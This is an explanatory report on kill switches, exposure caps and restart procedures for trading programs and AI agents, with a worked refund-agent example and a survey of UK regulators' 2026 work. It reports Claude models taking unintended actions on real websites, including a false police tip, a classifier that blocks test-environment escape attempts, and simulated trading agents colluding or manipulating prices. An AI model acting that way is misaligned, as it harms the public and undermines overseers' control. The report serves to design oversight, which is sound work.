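ESMA expects firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. A template from the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, has an entry for every relevant article, including the one on the kill switch. This format makes it hard to skip a subject, but a firm can still repeat Knight's mistake by writing that it has a kill switch without saying when anyone last used it.

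### What the FCA and ESMA found

For its 2025 review, the FCA read the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten small, medium and large firms, requested further data and held meetings. It found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but found weaknesses in every area it examined.

| Area | What most or all firms did | Weaknesses at some firms |
|---|---|---|
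| Self-assessment | Understood the requirements better than in 2018 | Left out whole subjects, such as IT outsourcing or compliance training |
| Releasing algorithms | Had written procedures | Policies were out of date, or the board received no information about releases |
| Conformance tests | Carried out the required tests | Procedures were vague and records poor |
| Simulated trading | Tested their own algorithms in their own simulations | Tests covered too few market conditions |
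| Pre-trade controls | Had adequate controls | Nobody clearly owned the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them |

The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each weakness. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator required attestations (formal assurances from a firm) from two of them to make sure they made progress. It had sent no further data requests by September 2025.

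All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all such firms had inadequate controls, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The FCA relied mainly on documents and conversations, and it doesn't report testing any controls itself. Its published findings don't mention kill switches.

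The 2024 review behind ESMA's briefing found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but ESMA doesn't say how many firms took part. The briefing isn't binding (ESMA, 2026) and aims to make national regulators' approaches more alike.

Its most useful advice is that firms should test a pre-trade control before they first use it, after a major change to its software, and after an incident or market change that suggests it may no longer work. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to the kill switch's logic, the data feeds or a machine-learning component.

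Small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Ten adjustments that each raise a program's average order size by 7% nearly double that size, although none of them looks important. A firm can guard against this by comparing the program with the last version it fully tested, as well as with yesterday's version.

### Measuring losses that didn't happen

A regulator can easily check whether a firm has a signed certificate, a list of algorithms and dated test results. FINRA still finds brokers that can't show which systems, controls or thresholds their annual review covered. Without those records, the next reviewer has to start again. But neither the FCA nor ESMA compares losses at firms with good and bad self-assessments, so their work doesn't show how much money the reviews save.

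Prevented losses are hard to measure, even within one firm. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of mistaken orders in 2022, but nobody knows how much those orders would have cost, because the market never reacted to them. ESMA wants firms to record how often each control triggers, which helps, but the counts are ambiguous. A limit may never trigger because traders make few mistakes, or because it is as loose as Merrill Lynch's limits were. One that triggers every day may be catching errors or needlessly interrupting traders.

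Firms can learn more by feeding deliberate mistakes into a test system. If the controls refuse 190 of 200 bad orders, the firm can investigate why the other ten got through. It can also run last year's genuine orders through the same controls to count how many are wrongly stopped. The two tests together show whether a limit is too loose or too tight, but only for the kinds of mistake the firm thought to include. FINRA acknowledges that even a reasonable program of supervision won't foresee every failure, so the firm also needs a cap on total exposure that works whatever the cause.

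### Retesting the stop for an AI agent

An operator should repeat the stop test whenever an AI agent's model, tools or permissions change. A new model may hand other agents work that the old one did itself, a new tool may have its own login, and a new permission may let the agent bypass the gateway. To run the test, the operator can give the agent a long task on test accounts, revoke its credentials halfway through, and check the outside systems for any action that arrives afterwards, including from scheduled jobs and other agents. If a supplier can update the model without telling the operator, the operator should also run the test on a fixed schedule. A change that fails the test shouldn't go live, even if the agent does its work well.

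## Designing a forced halt for an AI agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent pay refunds. The agent reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and pays when it finds that a refund is due. It normally pays about 60 refunds an hour at an average of $40, or $2,400 an hour, but then a fault makes it pay $600 a second.

Trading firms face a similar problem, and the shop can borrow most of their solution. But refunds are easier to count and block than much of what agents do, because they are all payments in dollars and all leave by one route.

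### What trading controls depend on

An exchange sets the format of every order it receives, so a price check written once works for every firm. An agent's tools have no common format, so each needs its own check, written by someone who knows what a bad request to it looks like. The refund agent, for example, uses a payment system, an order database and an e-mail account, and a limit on payments would not stop it from sending a false e-mail. A web browser is the hardest tool to check because it lets the agent do almost anything a person can do online. The shop can avoid much of this trouble by giving the agent narrow tools, since one that accepts only an order number and an amount is nearly as easy to check as a share order.

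US shares trade on a limited number of venues, and every order carries a broker's identifier, so NYSE knew whom to call when Knight's orders went wrong. An agent with a browser can act on millions of websites, whose owners may not know that a visitor is an AI agent, let alone who runs it. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), financial institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

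Exposure works as a limit because it is measured in dollars, which can be added together. There is no agreed way to add $2,000 of refunds, 50 e-mails and three deleted records. The shop could invent a points system, with one point for an e-mail, 100 for a deletion and a cap of 1,000 points a day. The agent could then send 1,000 e-mails or delete ten records, which may not be equally harmful. Separate caps for each kind of action are easier to justify, though a faulty agent can reach all of them on the same day.

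Trading also has a licensed gatekeeper, the broker, so the SEC could reach nearly every order by regulating one kind of firm. Most of the systems that agents act on have no such gatekeeper. Payments are a partial exception, since they go through banks and card companies that regulators already supervise. In November 2026, the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, a much wider group than the SEC had to deal with.

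Agents are also harder to test. A conventional trading program usually gives the same output for the same input, so replaying the orders of August 1, 2012, would have made Knight's router fail again. An AI agent may handle the same complaint correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, there is a 36% chance that 50 test runs will miss it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 runs.

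Finally, many agents run on the same few models, so they can fail together. If 200 shops each have a refund agent capped at $5,000, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in any month, about two agents fail in an average month and the shops lose up to $10,000 in total. If all 200 agents instead use one model and fail only when its supplier releases a bad update, nothing happens in 99 months out of 100, and in the other month the shops lose up to $1 million. The average loss and each shop's own risk are the same in both cases, so a shop looking only at its own agent couldn't tell them apart.

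Systems with different underlying models can still fail together if they share dependencies. Banks, technology companies and academics noted this in a February discussion recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice.

### The argument that AI trading is nothing new

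Some consortium members wanted their colleagues to consider whether AI creates any market risk that algorithmic trading didn't already. There is a strong case that it adds little. An order to sell 400,000 shares is the same order whether a trader, an old program or an AI model produced it. The same hard block can stop it, it counts toward the same capital threshold, and the broker has the same duty to check it. Trading programs also reacted to one another disastrously in May 2010, long before anyone let a language model trade.

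Other members replied that AI brings non-determinism (variation between runs) and effects of scale. Non-determinism is a serious problem for testing but a minor one for a cap, which works even if no one can predict what the program will do. Scale is the better objection, because if hundreds of firms' agents respond to the same news in the same way, the market can fall while each agent stays within its limits.

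Agents might also manipulate prices without planning to. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, describes a Wharton study that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs didn't communicate, but they could drift into manipulating the price by repeatedly responding to each other's trades. Neither a check on a single order nor a cap on one firm's exposure would catch this.

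The sceptics seem right about the controls on one firm's orders, but less convincing about the market as a whole. Their argument also doesn't extend far beyond trading, because it depends on brokers and exchanges already having working controls, and an online shop has to build its own.

### The Bank of England and market-wide stops

The Bank of England spent much of 2026 on the market-wide part of the problem.

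Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the description in April and said in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was already working on the subject. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), that work included scenario analysis and simulations, with tests of whether trading agents would herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together.

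In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' conference on June 30, Breeden (2026) argued that regulators should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI agents do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The speech suggested that designers could write public policy goals into the agents' objectives, or that authorities could add guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

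Exchanges already have circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone, whatever the cause. A new guardrail would add most if it stopped only AI agents. The nearest precedent is South Korea's sidecar, which restricts only program trading. To halt only agents, an exchange would need to know which orders came from them. EU firms must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, so a label for AI agents is feasible, but someone would have to define what counts as an AI agent.

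Stopping only the agents could also make a fall worse. If they had become the main buyers in some market, an exchange that removed them would leave sellers with few buyers. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised a related concern in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

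Hall had already explored two ways AI models might endanger financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). But in October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). That remark is compatible with the 2026 warning, because it was about how firms were using AI at the time, while the warning was about what agents could do.

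Researchers can test whether agents herd more than older programs. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents built on large language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, look for what makes the agents act alike, put the market under stress and try out interventions.

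The comparison with rule-based agents could largely settle the argument in the consortium. If both groups herd equally under stress, the sceptics have a strong case. If the language-model agents herd more, the researchers can vary the model, the instructions and the data to find out why. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has posted no results. A simulation can't show how real firms would respond, since a bank that is losing money may switch its agents off.

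In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Some members of the consortium had already worried that using a kill switch to shut off a faulty system might also impede payments across the financial system.

This objection is stronger for payments than for trading. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a blocked payment may be somebody's wages. A bank therefore needs a backup way to send payments before it installs a switch that can stop the usual one, and it has to test that the backup can carry the full load. It should also keep the agent's access separate from the payment system's own, so that staff can cut off the agent without shutting down the system.

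Business Quarter reports that by November the FPC wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence. The FPC also thought that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits, leaving banks and regulators less time to react, even if every agent did what its owner intended. A kill switch for faulty agents wouldn't prevent this. If 100,000 properly working agents moved their owners' savings to a safer bank on the same morning, stopping them would keep the owners from their own money.

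### How much authority agents have

For now, few financial firms let agents take such drastic actions. The best UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank and the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full version of the survey.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
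|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The 2% represents only about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even within the next year. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

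CIO Dive cites a June report on another survey, in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, had given them autonomy. Different definitions may explain much of the gap between this and the UK figure of 2%. If "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, the comparable UK figure is at least 46%.

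Both surveys count firms, so they don't show how much the agents do. One large bank with a broadly autonomous agent could put more money at risk than 40 small firms with restricted agents. The UK results are also self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence about the firms that took part.

Nearly all the firms in the survey had an AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. According to 凤凰网, 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about the security of outside AI systems, and only 24% said they understood those systems well. The SEC wouldn't let a US broker rely on an exchange's assurances about its own risk checks, and a bank has at least as much reason to check a supplier of AI models.

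### Slow detection at Anthropic

The FPC wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The AI developer Anthropic had reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that during tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

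In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Knight's trading, by contrast, moved prices, and the exchange called within minutes. A false tip doesn't move prices, and the police have no member identifier to look up. Problems with agents of this kind can therefore take far longer to notice than any in the trading record, which makes a plan that depends on noticing them even weaker.

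Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This broad stop presumably delayed tests that needed the internet. But it doesn't require anyone to predict which test will go wrong next, and the company can restore access one test at a time.

Anthropic had introduced a narrower control in August. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts an agent's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

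When an agent attempts a forbidden action, the system should end the task rather than only block the action. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of bad actions, and an agent attempts 20 of them. If the system only blocks the actions it catches, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. If the first catch ends the task, a bad action gets through only when the classifier misses the first attempt, which has a 5% chance. Real attempts by one agent are likely to resemble each other, so the difference would be smaller.

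### A cap for the refund agent

The fault makes the shop's agent issue 15 refunds a second, 900 times the usual rate, for a total of $600 a second. If the shop relies on monitoring and someone takes five minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent, it pays out $180,000.

Instead, the shop can put a $5,000 cap at a gateway that holds the only key to the payment system. The gateway adds up the refunds it has sent in the past 60 minutes, including any still pending, and blocks any refund that would take the total above $5,000. Starting from zero, the faulty agent reaches the cap in about eight seconds. The loss is at most $5,000, and less if genuine refunds have already used part of the cap.

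Once the cap has blocked a refund, it also has to keep blocking them. If it allows refunds again whenever the hourly total falls, the faulty agent can refund another $5,000 every hour. Over the 63 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, with nobody in the office, the shop could lose $315,000, which is more than it would lose in five minutes without any cap.

| Control | When it first acts | Most the fault can pay out |
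|---|---|---|
| A person stops the agent after five minutes | 5 minutes | $180,000 |
| $5,000 cap that reopens each hour, over a weekend | 8 seconds | $315,000 |
| $5,000 cap that stays shut | 8 seconds | $5,000 |
| Ten refunds a minute, at $40 each, then stays shut | Under 1 second | $400 |

The limit on the number of refunds acts soonest, but it does not stop a fault that sends one refund of $4,000. The shop should use both, and also block any single refund above perhaps $200 unless a person approves it.

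A cap of $5,000 is about twice the normal hourly refund total. Before choosing it, the shop should look at its busiest hours of the past year. If refunds triple after a holiday sale, genuine ones will reach $7,200 an hour and the cap will stop them, so the shop needs a higher cap that expires at the end of that week.

A warning at $4,000 makes more sense than one at half the cap, as some exchanges send, which would be useless here because $2,500 is a normal total for an hour. With the fast fault, the $4,000 warning would arrive less than two seconds before the stop, so it is mainly useful for a fault that builds up over an hour or more.

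### Stopping and restarting the agent

When the cap triggers, the gateway should block the agent's access to everything it can change, including the order records and the e-mail account, because nobody yet knows what is wrong and the agent may also be sending customers false information. The shop's checkout should keep working, so it needs different credentials from the agent's. Customers who want refunds can fill in a form until the agent is running again.

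People also need the power to stop the agent, since they may notice something the cap doesn't measure. If a false stop lasts two hours and leaves staff with 120 refunds to handle, at three minutes each and $30 an hour, it costs $180 in wages. The faulty agent would pay out that much in less than a third of a second. Anyone on the customer service desk should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking permission. Restarting it should take two people, including one who doesn't run the refund desk and has nothing to gain from clearing its backlog quickly.

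The payment company could enforce a second cap, perhaps $20,000 a day at first, that the shop can't raise by itself, because the gateway the shop wrote may also have a fault. Clearing firms do something similar for trading firms at NYSE. The daily cap would have to be higher if the agent worked through the night, because normal refunds would then come to $57,600 a day.

Next, staff have to find out what the agent did. They should ask the payment company for a list of refunds, because the agent's records may be wrong. At $40 each, there will be at most 125 refunds in the last hour. Staff can try to cancel any that are still pending, then compare the rest with customers' orders. Some customers may return money they weren't owed, so the final loss may be below $5,000.

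Unfinished tasks need as much care. The agent may have promised a customer a refund that the gateway then blocked. It may also have paid a refund but lost access before marking the order as refunded, and could then pay again after the restart. The gateway can prevent this by blocking any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above what the customer paid. Knight's router lacked the equivalent check of child orders against their parent order. The refund check wouldn't stop an agent from refunding every old order once, so the shop still needs the cap.

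Before the restart, the shop should replay the requests that led to the fault, using test accounts. One clean replay proves little, because the agent may have behaved differently this time. If the fault occurred in about one run in 50, the shop needs the 150 clean runs mentioned earlier. The shop should also test the stop again.

The backlog can cause a second stop. Two hours of waiting refunds at the normal rate total $4,800. If the agent pays them all as soon as it returns, only $200 remains under the cap for new requests, and a few genuine refunds will trigger it. Staff can clear the backlog by hand, or the gateway can release it over several hours. A temporary cap of $500 for the first hour would limit the damage if the repair hasn't worked, though it would leave most of that hour's refunds to staff.

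### What the cap misses

A slow fault can stay under the cap indefinitely. If the agent pays $1,500 an hour in mistaken refunds on top of the usual $2,400, the total is $3,900, which is below the $4,000 warning. Over a full day, the shop loses $36,000. A person can catch this kind of fault fairly easily by checking refunds at random. If good and bad refunds are of similar size, about 38% are wrong, and the chance that ten picked at random are all good is less than 1%. To recognise a bad refund, the checker has to look at the order and the complaint as well as the amount.

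A spending cap does not catch the opposite fault, in which the agent wrongly refuses every refund. Customers bear the loss, and the shop loses nothing at first. The shop can also set a minimum, such as a warning when refunds fall below $500 in a normally busy hour.

The gateway also has to include anything else of value the agent can issue, such as gift cards or discount codes, in the capped total. E-mails are harder to control, because a single one can cause harm and a cap on their number wouldn't prevent it. The agent might send one customer another customer's address, or promise a $10,000 refund that the shop then has to honour or dispute. For messages about money, the shop could let the agent choose from approved templates and have the gateway fill in the amount after it has accepted the refund.
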